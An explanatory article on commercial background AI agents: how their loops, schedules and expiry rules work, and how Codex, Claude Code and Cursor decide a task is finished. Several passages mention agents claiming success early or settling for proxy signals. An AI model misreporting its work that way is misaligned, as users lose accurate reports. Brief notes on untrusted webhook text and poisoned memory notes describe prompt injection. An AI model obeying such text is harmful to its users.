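# Persistent background agents and multi-day autonomous runs in commercial products

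## What background agents are and how a run works

A background agent is an AI system that keeps working while nobody watches it. Software companies sell such agents to programmers and other businesses, and offer them to the public as personal assistants. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) lists jobs that agents were already doing unattended inside companies in November 2026: fixing broken builds (a build turns source code into a runnable program), testing releases, triaging alerts and working through backlogs of bugs. Some of these jobs take minutes, some take more than a day, and some, such as watching for alerts, have no set end. A chatbot stops after every reply because a person is there to read it, but a background agent needs some other reason to stop.

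An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the result before choosing again. The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, runs the loop, supplies the tools, stores the history and enforces the limits.

### One small job, from prompt to end

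In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) of OpenAI describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles a small job. A programmer asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Before the model receives the request, the harness places it at the end of a much longer prompt, after general instructions, a list of tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder.

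The model responds with a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The model may then call a tool to read another file or make an edit, and each time the harness appends the result and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, here a report that it has added a diagram. Control then returns to the programmer. Everything from the request to that message is one turn, and a turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

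The programmer in Bolin's example then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed. This opens a second turn. Because Codex keeps each request to the model self-contained, the harness sends the whole history of the first turn along with the complaint. If every step adds about k tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the nth call carries about nk tokens, and n calls together carry about kn(n+1)/2. After a hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each, the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent about five million in total. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation, because each new prompt begins with the exact text of the last one and the server can reuse its earlier work. The computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to n instead of n². Changing the model, tools or permissions partway through can break the match between prompts, and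 the server then has to repeat the computation.

Caching does not shorten the conversation, however. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output, and a long job will outgrow it. Codex handles this by compaction. Once the history passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, and the work continues from there. Users of early versions had to type a command to compact the history; Codex now does it automatically. But the software engineer Osmani (2026) warns in *Long-running Agents* that a goal loses fidelity when the system summarises it repeatedly, and that this is the most common reason an agent does something its user never asked for. He offers this as a practitioner's judgement and gives no counts.

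What the model reads at a given moment therefore differs from what the system has stored. The stored transcript of messages and tool calls is called the session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), on the company's hosted service for running agents, devotes a section to the distinction between the session and the context window. In that service, the session is an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says an engineer can reconstruct a whole run from this log.

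A run is one continuous stretch of work, made of one or more turns, after which the agent sleeps or ends. If a script had sent the second message about the diagram instead of the programmer, the two turns would have been a single run with nobody present. Osmani describes a very simple script like this, which programmers call the Ralph loop. It picks an unfinished item from a list, calls the agent, runs the tests, records what happened and returns to the list. Most of the machinery in commercial products is a more robust version of this script.

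### Three kinds of product

Products differ in what replaces the person at the keyboard. In the simplest case, a person sets one large task and leaves. Osmani's examples, from April 2026, are Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, whose cloud agents run on the company's servers, so the job continues after the user closes their laptop.

A second kind of product repeats a small job. Someone writes the instruction once, and a clock or an event starts each run. The vendor HatchWorks describes two that Anthropic shipped in 2026. Claude Cowork's scheduled tasks run hourly, daily or weekly. Claude Code's routines can also start when another program sends a web request or when something happens on the code-hosting site GitHub. The hosted agents run on schedules too. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* has an agent that pulls 30 days of usage figures and flags surges.

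An always-on assistant has a standing mandate, an instruction with no end point, such as "look after my inbox". It wakes repeatedly and may choose its own tasks. In October 2026, Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* described three such assistants: OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark. All three run in the cloud and keep working after the user closes the app or locks the phone.

| Kind of product | What starts a run | Examples | Source and date |
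|---|---|---|---|
| Long single job | A person sets one task | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor cloud agents | Osmani, April 2026 |
| Scheduled or event-triggered agent | A clock or an outside event | Claude Cowork scheduled tasks, Claude Code routines | HatchWorks, undated |
| Always-on assistant | Events, timers, or work the agent has chosen | Dots, Muse, Gemini Spark | Shivam, October 2026 |

*Nine agents now work while you sleep* (Dimache, 2026) draws the lines differently. It groups Anthropic's routines with Dots, Muse, OpenClaw (an open-source agent), Amazon Quick and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot because these agents have their own computing resources, can access the user's accounts, start without a prompt and can in some cases spend money. That grouping is probably more useful for writing a company's security policy. For the question of when work ends, it matters more who decides the next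 task, and in that respect a routine that reviews each new code change differs a great deal from an assistant that looks for things to do.

### The sleep and wake cycle

The name "always-on" describes the user's experience. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developers' guide from November, explains that the agent "spends most of its time asleep", meaning that no model is running and the agent consumes no tokens. When an event arrives, such as a new email or a timer going off, the harness starts a session. The agent loop runs as it did for the README, and the run saves a record of what happened to storage that persists after it ends. The agent then goes back to sleep until the next event.

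An always-on agent runs the same loop as an ordinary one but differs in what surrounds it. Anthropic names five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. These determine when the agent wakes, what it remembers between runs, what it may do and how its work reaches the user. If every email or alert called the agent directly, two that arrived together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose one. Instead, each source writes its events to the inbox, a durable list that is usually a database table, and a separate worker program takes them off. Each event has a recorded status, and duplicates are discarded.

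Cloudflare, which rents out computing infrastructure, uses much the same design. Its documentation, in *Long-running agents*, calls agents "durable identities, not always-on processes". Stored data, schedules and checkpoints (saved states from which work can resume) survive while the agent sleeps, but variables held only in memory and open network requests are lost. In *Autonomous agents that sleep*, the blogger veelenga goes further by treating the agent as a function. A small conventional program keeps running, tracks everything pending, and calls the agent for one turn whenever a test result or a reviewer's comment comes in.

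These descriptions come from the people who build the products. They are good evidence of how the products work, but they don't show how much of the day a given assistant is idle, which depends on how many events its owner lets through. Anthropic attributes the recent revival of such agents to models becoming cheaper and better at judging when to check in with the user. It reports that its Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one long coding benchmark, compared with 40% less on typical workloads.

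### What it means for work to end

The word "done" can refer to a turn, a run, a task or a mandate. A turn ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. The harness can detect this mechanically, but the work may not be finished. The first turn of the README job ended with a claim of success, and the programmer still wanted changes. Bolin notes that the closing message may also be a question to the user. If the user is asleep, the turn still ends and the job stalls.

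A run ends when the harness starts no further turns, whether because the agent has finished, the money has run out or the machine has failed. A task ends when its completion condition is met, meaning a statement has become true or a test has passed. A large task may need many runs, and any of them can end without meeting the condition. A mandate outlasts these runs and tasks, and ends when somebody withdraws it or it reaches an expiry date.

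Whether there is a completion condition at all depends on the instruction, and instructions come in three shapes.

Some instructions ask the agent to reach a particular state, for example by adding a diagram or making the tests pass. The agent can stop as soon as it reaches that state. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces an "outcomes" feature of this kind, in which the system grades each draft against the customer's guidelines and returns only those that meet them. The agent might never finish, though, because the state can turn out to be impossible to reach.

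Other instructions require the agent to maintain a state, such as keeping the build working. That state has to hold from then on, so no single check can complete the instruction. A build that works at noon may be broken by one o'clock. The sleep and wake cycle handles this by dividing the instruction into tasks that can be finished. Each time the build breaks, the agent starts a run to make that particular build pass. The instruction stays in force after the run ends.

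"Make the website faster" is harder to handle because it doesn't specify how fast is good enough. If the agent cuts a page's load time from two seconds to 1.9, it can still try to make the page faster. An agent with a maintenance mandate can sleep while nothing is wrong, but an agent told to improve something always has something else to try. It stops only when a budget runs out, a person steps in, or it judges that further effort is pointless. The user can fix this by adding a threshold that a test can check, such as "Every page must load in under one second." Osmani advises users to write down testable completion criteria before the agent starts, and considers this the most valuable single step in preparing a long run.

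### Time horizons are not running times

How long an agent runs is also a poor guide to how difficult its work is. People often confuse the two when they quote the field's best-known measure, the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs.

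To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR first measures how long its tasks take humans. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it uses expert estimates instead. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. The agent's probability of success on a task that takes a human time t is p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)^b equals one quarter, which is a quarter of h when b = 1.

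This formula does not include the agent's own working time. According to METR's page, the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a January note by one of the measure's main authors, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. METR also asks readers to take the error bars seriously. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

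A background agent can run for much longer than any single task it performs. METR measures task length by serial work, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. An assistant that sorts email for a year may never handle a task longer than a few minutes, so its time horizon could be short. An agent can also finish in an hour what would take an engineer a day.

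METR warned on its page in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and state in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

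The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published about its own researchers. The company counts eight hours of continuous machine work as one "agent workday", and its agents now put in 5.7 of these per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours of work in every 24, which is possible because more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October. But OpenAI measures the tasks by how long they would take a person. The agents succeeded 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours.

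## How scheduled and event-triggered agents start, and when they lapse

A person who starts a background agent by hand knows it is running, but a schedule can keep starting runs after its owner has stopped thinking about it. How long the work continues then depends on what makes the schedule lapse, and the rules vary even within one product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one kind of schedule that deletes itself after a week and another that runs until someone turns it off or it loses access to something it needs.

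### From saved prompt to report

Anthropic's November 2026 documentation for cloud scheduled tasks gives the example of an agent that tidies a software team's list of bug reports and requests. Every weeknight, the agent reads the items that have arrived since its last run, labels them, assigns owners and posts a summary on Slack. The user sets this up once by saving a prompt, one or more code repositories, a model and connections to outside services, then adding a trigger, which is the schedule or event that starts a run. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a similar setup that includes a list of tools the agent may use, such as one for opening a pull request, which is a proposed code change that waits for review.

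The saved prompt has to work without its author present. Anthropic asks users to spell out what the agent should do and what success looks like. OpenAI's *Automations*, the May 2026 guide to scheduled work in Codex, says that if the agent will keep returning to the same conversation, the prompt should also explain how to tell whether anything is worth reporting, and when to stop. OpenAI recommends trying the prompt by hand first and reviewing the first few results once the schedule is running.

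Most of these products accept schedules in cron format, which Unix systems have long used to run programs at set times. A cron expression has five fields, for minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, so `0 9 * * 1-5` means nine o'clock on weekdays. Claude Code's /loop command, which repeats a prompt inside an open session, uses the user's own time zone, but a cloud task uses UTC. A user in New York who copies the expression unchanged from /loop to a cloud task gets a run at four or five in the morning.

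At the scheduled time, Anthropic's service makes a fresh copy of each repository, opens a new session and gives the model the saved prompt. Nobody typed the prompt at that moment, so it can't count as consent to any action that needs approval during the run. The agent loop then runs as usual. *The Agentic Runtime*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's hosted agents, contrasts the agent, which tries another approach when it meets an unexpected error, with an ordinary cron job, which halts.

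Other schedules return to an existing session. The /loop command does this, and Codex offers both arrangements. A standalone Codex automation starts afresh each time, while a "thread automation" resumes the same conversation, for instance to check on a slow command until it finishes. A continuing session keeps the context from earlier runs, but its history grows each time, whereas a fresh session starts with a short prompt and needs some other record of those runs. Cursor's *Automations* documentation (November 2026) describes one such record, a set of named notes that the agent can read and write across runs. Cursor warns that an automation which handles untrusted input could save misleading or malicious notes that affect later runs.

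In the weeknight example, the result goes to Slack. Codex puts findings in an inbox called Triage and archives the run if there is nothing to report. Claude Code also lists each finished cloud run as succeeded, failed or cancelled, but Anthropic cautions that the status reflects how the session ended, not whether the task was completed. A run that hit a blocked website or lacked a tool it needed can still be listed as succeeded, so the user has to open the transcript to check whether the work was done.

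Programs that wait for an agent's result have a similar problem, because an automation in Cursor can continue in later runs on the same agent. A finished run therefore doesn't prove that the automation has finished, and Cursor's API doesn't mark the last run. Cursor suggests checking for ten more minutes after the latest run ends, but says another could still start after that.

### Events, duplicates and floods

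A schedule suits work that builds up steadily, but it works poorly for urgent events. An agent that checks for failures every hour may detect one 59 minutes late, and it uses tokens on every check that finds nothing. An event trigger starts the run when the failure happens. In another of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool sends a web request when errors cross a threshold. The agent then looks up the failing code, compares it with recent changes and opens a draft pull request with a proposed fix.

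The request can carry text, such as the body of the alert. Anyone who obtains the task's access token can also send text, so Anthropic labels this text as untrusted data and tells the model to ignore any instructions in it unless the saved prompt directs otherwise. If the saved prompt doesn't mention the alert, the agent will treat it as background information.

Cursor supports more kinds of events. Its agents can start when someone pushes new code, an automated check finishes, an incident opens on the alerting service PagerDuty, or a colleague reacts to a Slack message with a chosen emoji. An automation can have several triggers and runs when any of them fires.

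The durable inbox that keeps a crash from losing events must also handle duplicates. A program that sends an event and gets no reply can't tell whether the event or the reply was lost, so the safe course is to send the event again. If each event carries a unique identifier, the inbox can recognise and discard the second copy. Cursor offers a version of this for automations that belong to its Projects feature. The sender attaches a key to its request, and a retry with the same key and content returns the first run instead of starting another. Cursor rejects a request that reuses the key with different content.

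An agent can still repeat work even when the system discards duplicate events. Abnormal AI's *Agent Reliability Is a Distributed Systems Problem* describes how this happened at a security company whose agent investigates suspicious emails. In the company's earlier system, each message in the queue represented one complete run. If the agent failed partway, the system put the message in a retry queue and later ran the whole agent again, because the queue tracked only the message and not the steps the agent had completed. After a set number of failures, the message went to a separate queue for engineers to investigate. This design was reasonable while runs were short, and repeating an email classification only uses more time and tokens. But under the same design, an agent that failed just after paying an invoice could pay it twice.

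Anthropic and OpenAI handle bursts of events differently. Anthropic limits how many GitHub events can start runs in an hour, for each task and for each account, and drops any beyond the limit until the hour resets. At busy times, its cloud tasks therefore lack the guarantee that a durable inbox provides. Anthropic allows triggers to be combined, so a user can recover some of the loss by adding a nightly schedule to the same task, with a prompt telling the agent to look for pull requests nobody has reviewed. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, gives a limit of 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's event-triggered tasks. OpenAI may also group several events together, which uses fewer runs but gives the agent more to sort out in each.

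### Where the schedule lives

A scheduled task can start only if some program is running to check the time. Claude Code has three schedulers, which differ mainly in where that program runs.

The /loop command needs an open session on the user's computer. After a user types a command such as `/loop 5m check the deploy`, Claude Code checks every second for due prompts. It places them in a low-priority queue and runs them between turns, so they never interrupt work in progress. A session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks. Closing the terminal stops them unless the user first moves the session to the background.

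If the user leaves out the interval, the model chooses one after each firing. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, the wait is between a minute and an hour, shorter when a build is about to finish and longer when nothing is pending. The model can also end the loop. If it neither schedules another firing nor ends the loop, Claude Code wakes it once more about 20 minutes later, and ends the loop if the model again does neither.

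Anthropic's desktop app runs desktop tasks only while the app is open and the computer is awake. It checks the schedule every minute and opens a new session for each run. Users can't choose a schedule more frequent than hourly in the form for creating a task, but according to Anthropic's November documentation, they can ask Claude to set one, for example to run tests every 30 minutes.

Cloud tasks don't need the user's computer. Anthropic launched them as "routines" on 14 April 2026, according to *The Agentic Runtime*. They run at most once an hour. In April, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* described a daily cap on how many runs an account could start, with one-off runs exempt. By November, Anthropic had hourly limits for each way of starting a run, and one-off runs counted towards them.

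A scheduled run may come due when the agent can't start it. When the computer wakes, the desktop app checks the past seven days and starts one catch-up run, for the most recent run it missed, so a daily task that missed six days runs once. With the /loop command, if several runs come due while the model is busy, Claude Code runs the prompt once when the model is free. If the session was closed, Claude Code doesn't make up the missed runs and waits for the next scheduled time after the user resumes the session.

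One catch-up run is enough for a question about the present, such as whether a build is passing, but not for a prompt that covers a fixed period. OpenAI's Codex guide includes an automation that looks for bugs in the user's code changes from the last 24 hours. If the desktop app ran that prompt once after missing six daily runs, most of the week's changes would go unchecked. The weeknight job avoids this because its prompt covers everything since the last run. Anthropic also points out that a task set for 9 am might run at 11 pm if the computer slept all day, and suggests using the prompt to tell the agent what to do when it starts late.

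| Scheduler | Where it runs | Shortest interval | After a restart | When it lapses | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code /loop | Session on the user's computer | 1 minute | Fixed-interval tasks return when the user resumes the session, but self-paced loops don't | After seven days | Anthropic, October 2026; Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Code desktop task | Desktop app on the user's computer | 1 minute, or 1 hour through the form | One catch-up run for the past seven days | No expiry listed | Anthropic, October 2026; Anthropic, November 2026 |
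| Claude Code cloud task | Anthropic's servers or the customer's own | 1 hour | The user's computer plays no part | No expiry listed, but turns off after 72 hours without a GitHub connection | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| ChatGPT scheduled task | ChatGPT, with some tasks tied to the user's computer | 1 hour on paid plans, 1 day on the free plan | The task stays in the user's account | May pause when inactive | OpenAI, November 2026 |
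| Codex project automation | Codex app on the user's computer | Custom cron schedule, no minimum listed | Needs the app running and the project on disk | No expiry listed | OpenAI, May 2026 |
| Cursor automation | Cloud agent | Cron schedule, no minimum listed | The user's computer plays no part | No expiry listed, but stops if its service account disappears | Cursor, November 2026 |

### What a forgotten loop can cost

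Anthropic deletes recurring /loop tasks seven days after their creation, following one last firing, and gives the reason that this "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". The bound is easy to work out. A five-minute loop has 12 scheduled times an hour, so in seven days it can fire at most

12 × 24 × 7 = 2,016 times.

At the shortest interval, one minute, the maximum is 10,080 firings. The actual number is usually lower because firings that come due during a long turn merge into one.

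If the five-minute loop uses 20,000 tokens each time it fires to read its instructions, run a check and write a line of output, a forgotten loop would use 40.3 million tokens in the week before it expires. At an average price of $3 per million tokens, that would cost about $121.

The assumption of 20,000 tokens may be too low, because /loop stays in one session and each firing also sends the history of the earlier ones. If compaction kept that history at an average of 100,000 tokens, and the model made only one call per firing, it would read about 202 million tokens over the week. Caching reduces the cost of rereading, and Anthropic schedules the five-minute loop to take advantage of it. The company starts most other recurring /loop tasks late to spread the load on its servers, by up to half the gap between runs and never more than 30 minutes. But a run exactly five minutes after the last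 would begin just after a five-minute prompt cache had expired, so Claude Code starts each run of the five-minute loop 15 seconds sooner.

Users can avoid many of these scheduled runs. Claude Code's Monitor tool runs a small background script to check for changes and passes each line of the script's output to the model. Anthropic says this often responds faster and uses fewer tokens than repeating a prompt.

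### Schedules without an end date

The seven-day limit applies to useful loops as well as forgotten ones, so a user who wants to keep a loop has to cancel it and create it again before the week is out. For anything longer, Anthropic points users to desktop and cloud tasks, and its documentation lists no expiry date for either. A forgotten hourly cloud task can therefore end up using more tokens than a five-minute loop that expires. After 84 days, the hourly task has run 2,016 times, as many as the five-minute loop can in seven days. Over a year it runs 8,760 times, which comes to about 175 million tokens at the same 20,000 tokens per run.

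Cloud tasks can stop automatically in some cases. If the task's GitHub connection lapses, Anthropic skips runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the task off. It puts tasks on hold while a subscription is paused, and rejects runs once the user reaches a usage limit, unless the account has paid credits. One-off tasks turn off after they run. None of these stops depends on whether anyone still wants the results, so a nightly summary that the whole team ignores will keep arriving as long as the account is in order.

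OpenAI tries to detect tasks that users have stopped attending to, at least in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* reports that tasks run at most once an hour and pause automatically if the user goes inactive. In June 2026, IT Brief New Zealand wrote only that unattended tasks may pause after a period of inactivity. OpenAI's help page from November says that "inactive tasks may pause automatically" but doesn't define inactivity or give a length of time, so users can't predict when a task will pause.

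This matters most for tasks that are meant to stay silent most of the time. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks check for a change, such as the delivery of a parcel, and notify the user only when there is something relevant to report. If one goes three weeks without a message, the user can't tell whether nothing has changed or the task has paused. When an event-triggered task stops responding, OpenAI advises users to check for a pause, a request for approval or a broken connection to the app. The model does the same background work even when it posts no update, so a silent task can still use up the plan's allowance.

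A stopping rule is better informed when it depends on the task itself. A ChatGPT monitoring task can have an end condition, so one that tracks a parcel can stop once the parcel arrives. A recurring birthday reminder has no natural end, and OpenAI's screenshot of one shows its end date set to "Never". OpenAI also limits how many tasks can be active at once, from three on the free plan to 15 on the most expensive plans, so a user at the limit must pause or delete a task before adding another.

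Users may also have schedules they didn't create. According to OpenAI's help page, connecting a bank or other financial account to ChatGPT may automatically create a weekly finances update, which continues until the user pauses or deletes it.

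## How an agent decides that its task is finished

By default, the model doing the work decides when the task is finished, because its first message without a tool call ends the turn. Giving the agent more freedom to act doesn't change this. For example, Claude Code's auto mode approves tool calls without asking the user, but according to Anthropic, Claude still stops when it judges the work done.

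The default suits small edits, but on a long task the model may stop too early. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) reports that even the strongest models often lose track of what they are doing or stop with the task partly done. A user who is present would tell the agent to continue, and OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists messages that users type after every turn, such as "Keep going" and "Now check the tests". An unattended product needs another way to send those messages and a rule for when to stop.

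### The Ralph loop

The simplest solution is the Ralph loop, a short script that checks for a completion signal each time the agent stops and, if there is none, restarts the agent on the same prompt. The signal can be anything the script can recognise, such as an agreed word in the agent's last message or a to-do list with no open items.

How much the script verifies depends on the signal that ends the loop. If the agent ends it by writing "DONE", the script checks only that the word is there, and the model doing the work still decides whether the task is finished. Requiring the word does prevent some accidental stops. If the signal is a passing test suite, the script checks the work itself, but only as far as the tests cover it. If the signal never appears, the loop continues until a person or a limit stops it.

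In April 2026, OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex, which keeps the agent looping until it evaluates the goal as complete or uses up its token budget. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) therefore calls the command OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. A basic Ralph loop can start each attempt with an empty history, but *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that each pass in Codex builds on the context of earlier turns.

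### How Codex pursues a goal

In one of OpenAI's examples, the user types /goal followed by an instruction to reduce p95 checkout latency below 120 milliseconds on a benchmark while keeping the correctness tests passing. The p95 latency is the response time that 95% of requests stay within. According to OpenAI's *Prompting* guide, the instruction serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria.

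Codex saves the goal separately from the conversation. *Codex /goal Implementation*, by the programmer patleeman (2026), describes a database table with one goal per thread (OpenAI's word for a session). According to *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, the blogger 60ke's reading of the source code, each record contains an objective of up to 4,000 characters, a status, an optional token budget, and the tokens and seconds used so far. Repeated compaction can blur a goal, but Codex can show the model the saved wording again each time. The record also survives a restart. *Codex Source Dive (II)*, Shi's reading of the code, adds that attaching the goal to a thread keeps it from affecting unrelated work.

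In June 2026, OpenAI's guide listed four states for a goal: active, paused, complete and budget-limited. 60ke's reading of the code adds blocked and usage-limited.

| State | Who sets it | What happens next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The user, or the model at the user's request | Codex can start further turns | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Paused | The user, or Codex after an interruption | Codex waits for the user to resume | OpenAI, June 2026 |
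| Complete | The model | Codex starts no further turns for the goal | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Budget-limited | Codex | The model sums up its progress and stops | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Blocked | The model | Codex waits for the user | 60ke, undated |
| Usage-limited | Codex | The model stops substantive work | 60ke and Shi, undated |

The model has little control over this record. It may create a goal only when the user explicitly asks for one, and the update tool lets it mark a goal only as complete or blocked. Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal.

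When a turn ends, Codex checks whether it may start another. The goal must be active and within budget, the thread must have no other work pending, and the user must have no message waiting, since messages go ahead of automatic work. Codex also doesn't continue in Plan mode, where users want proposals rather than changes. Just before the new turn begins, Codex checks the database again in case the user has changed or cleared the goal.

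If these checks pass, Codex adds a continuation prompt to the conversation as a hidden user message. The prompt repeats the objective, gives the tokens used and remaining, and tells the model not to redefine success as something smaller or easier. It also requires an audit in which the model treats completion as unproven, derives concrete requirements from the objective, and checks them against the current state of the work. According to the prompt text quoted by 60ke, the audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work".

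*Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, May 2026) describes the audit as a checklist that maps each requirement to evidence. The model must not accept proxy signals, so passing tests aren't enough if the goal asks for something the tests don't cover. In the latency example, OpenAI considers the task unfinished if latency falls only from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it falls below 120 but a correctness test now fails. If the benchmark won't run, Codex should report the obstacle instead of claiming success.

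When the audit succeeds, the model calls the update tool to mark the goal complete. This reverses the default, in which the model finishes by not calling a tool.

The rules for giving up are stricter. According to the tool's description, as reproduced on the Chinese developer site CSDN, the model may mark a goal blocked only if the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive turns and the model cannot make meaningful progress without the user or some outside change. If the user resumes a blocked goal, the count starts again. The rule appears to be an instruction to the model, with no counter in the program, so it depends on the model counting correctly.

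If an automatic turn includes no tool call, Codex also waits for something else to happen in the thread, such as a new message from the user, before it starts another. For example, the model might use such a turn to write that everything is finished, without calling the update tool. The goal's status would then still be "active" although nothing was running, and a user who looked only at the status could think the agent was still working.

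In Codex, the model that does the work also decides when it is finished. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* explains that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition". The continuation prompt tells the model to look for evidence, but OpenAI's guides describe no other model or program that checks its decision.

### How Claude Code checks a condition

Anthropic has a separate model decide whether the task is finished. Claude Code's /goal command takes a condition of up to 4,000 characters, which also serves as the first instruction. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to the evaluator, a small, fast model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* named Haiku as the default evaluator on the company's own service. The November version mentions only the small model that the user has configured.

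The evaluator returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason. If the condition is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. If it is "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. If it is "impossible", Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure. An earlier version, described in the third-party guide claudekit, allowed only yes or no, so a condition that could never be met would presumably have kept getting a no.

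The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what appears in the conversation. "All tests in test/auth pass" works as a condition because Claude runs the tests and the output appears in the transcript. Anthropic advises users to name one measurable end state, say how Claude should prove it, and add any constraints, such as leaving other test files alone. Users can also add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns". Claude reports its progress against the limit, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether it has been reached, because no program enforces it directly.

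Claude Code postpones the evaluation while a background command or helper agent is still running. After 30 minutes of delay, it prompts Claude to check on those tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later, and later ones come every two hours. While the session is idle, Claude Code starts at most three check-ins before it waits for the user.

Claude Code can also clear a goal without a verdict from the evaluator. This happens when credit runs out, the model is unavailable, the conversation is too long for compaction to fix, or login fails and Claude Code manages its own credentials. The user must then fix the problem and set the goal again. Other errors leave the goal in place. In interactive sessions on recent versions, Claude Code retries up to three times after a temporary fault such as an overloaded server, then pauses. It pauses immediately if a retry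 would hit the same error, as with a usage limit. If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user with the goal still set.

The judge in Codex can open any file and rerun any test, but it is the same model that decided the work was ready. Claude Code's evaluator had no part in the work, but it has to rely on what the working model has shown. Neither company's guide gives an error rate for its judge, so we can't tell from the guides which product stops at the right moment more often.

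### Stop hooks

Claude Code's /goal is a shortcut for a more general mechanism called a hook, which is a check that the user attaches to a fixed point in the agent's work. A Stop hook runs whenever Claude finishes responding, whether or not the task is complete, but not when the user interrupts. A /goal condition lasts for one session, while a Stop hook is saved in a settings file and applies to every session the file covers.

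Most hooks are scripts, so the user can replace a model's judgement with a test. When a script ends, it returns a number called an exit code. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that if the script returns exit code 2 with a written reason, Claude receives the reason and keeps working. Exit code 0 allows Claude to stop.

According to Anthropic's hooks guide, any exit code besides 0 and 2 lets the action go ahead on most events, unless the hook gives other instructions. Test programs commonly return 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only passed this code along could let Claude stop while tests were failing. One of Anthropic's examples avoids this by running the tests and converting any failure into exit code 2. It uses a related hook, TaskCompleted, which runs when the agent marks an item on its task list as done, so it can reject items one at a time.

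A faulty Stop hook script might never let the agent stop. Claude Code therefore overrides the hook after it has made Claude continue eight times in a row, but resets the count whenever Claude calls a tool. This limit ends a loop in which Claude only writes replies to the hook, but not one in which Claude edits a file and fails the same test on every attempt.

Anthropic also gives scripts a flag that is true when Claude is already continuing because of a Stop hook. Its sample script lets Claude stop whenever the flag is true, which prevents an endless loop. But a user who copies the sample unchanged gets a hook that blocks only once, so Claude can stop on its next attempt even if the tests still fail.

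Hooks can also call a model. A prompt hook, the type that /goal uses, makes a single call. An agent hook starts a helper agent that can read files and run commands before it answers, with a default limit of 60 seconds and 50 turns of tool use. The helper judges the work with a fresh view and access to the real files, but Anthropic labels agent hooks experimental and recommends scripts for production work.

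### Planners, workers and a judge at Cursor

Cursor's long-running agents, which it opened to customers on its higher subscription tiers in February 2026, propose a plan and wait for a person to approve it before they start work. Cursor does this because, it says, a slightly wrong assumption can lead to a completely wrong solution by the end of a long task. After approval, several agents check each other's work as they follow the plan. In its announcement, Cursor doesn't say what test ends the run or which agent makes the final decision.

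An earlier Cursor experiment had a clearer rule, under which a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) summarises an account of the experiment by Wilson Lin of Cursor, who ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, and workers carried them out. A summary by the software vendor ZenML adds that workers didn't coordinate with one another, and that each finished its assigned task before submitting its changes. If the judge decided to continue, the next cycle started fresh, which helped to counter drift and tunnel vision.

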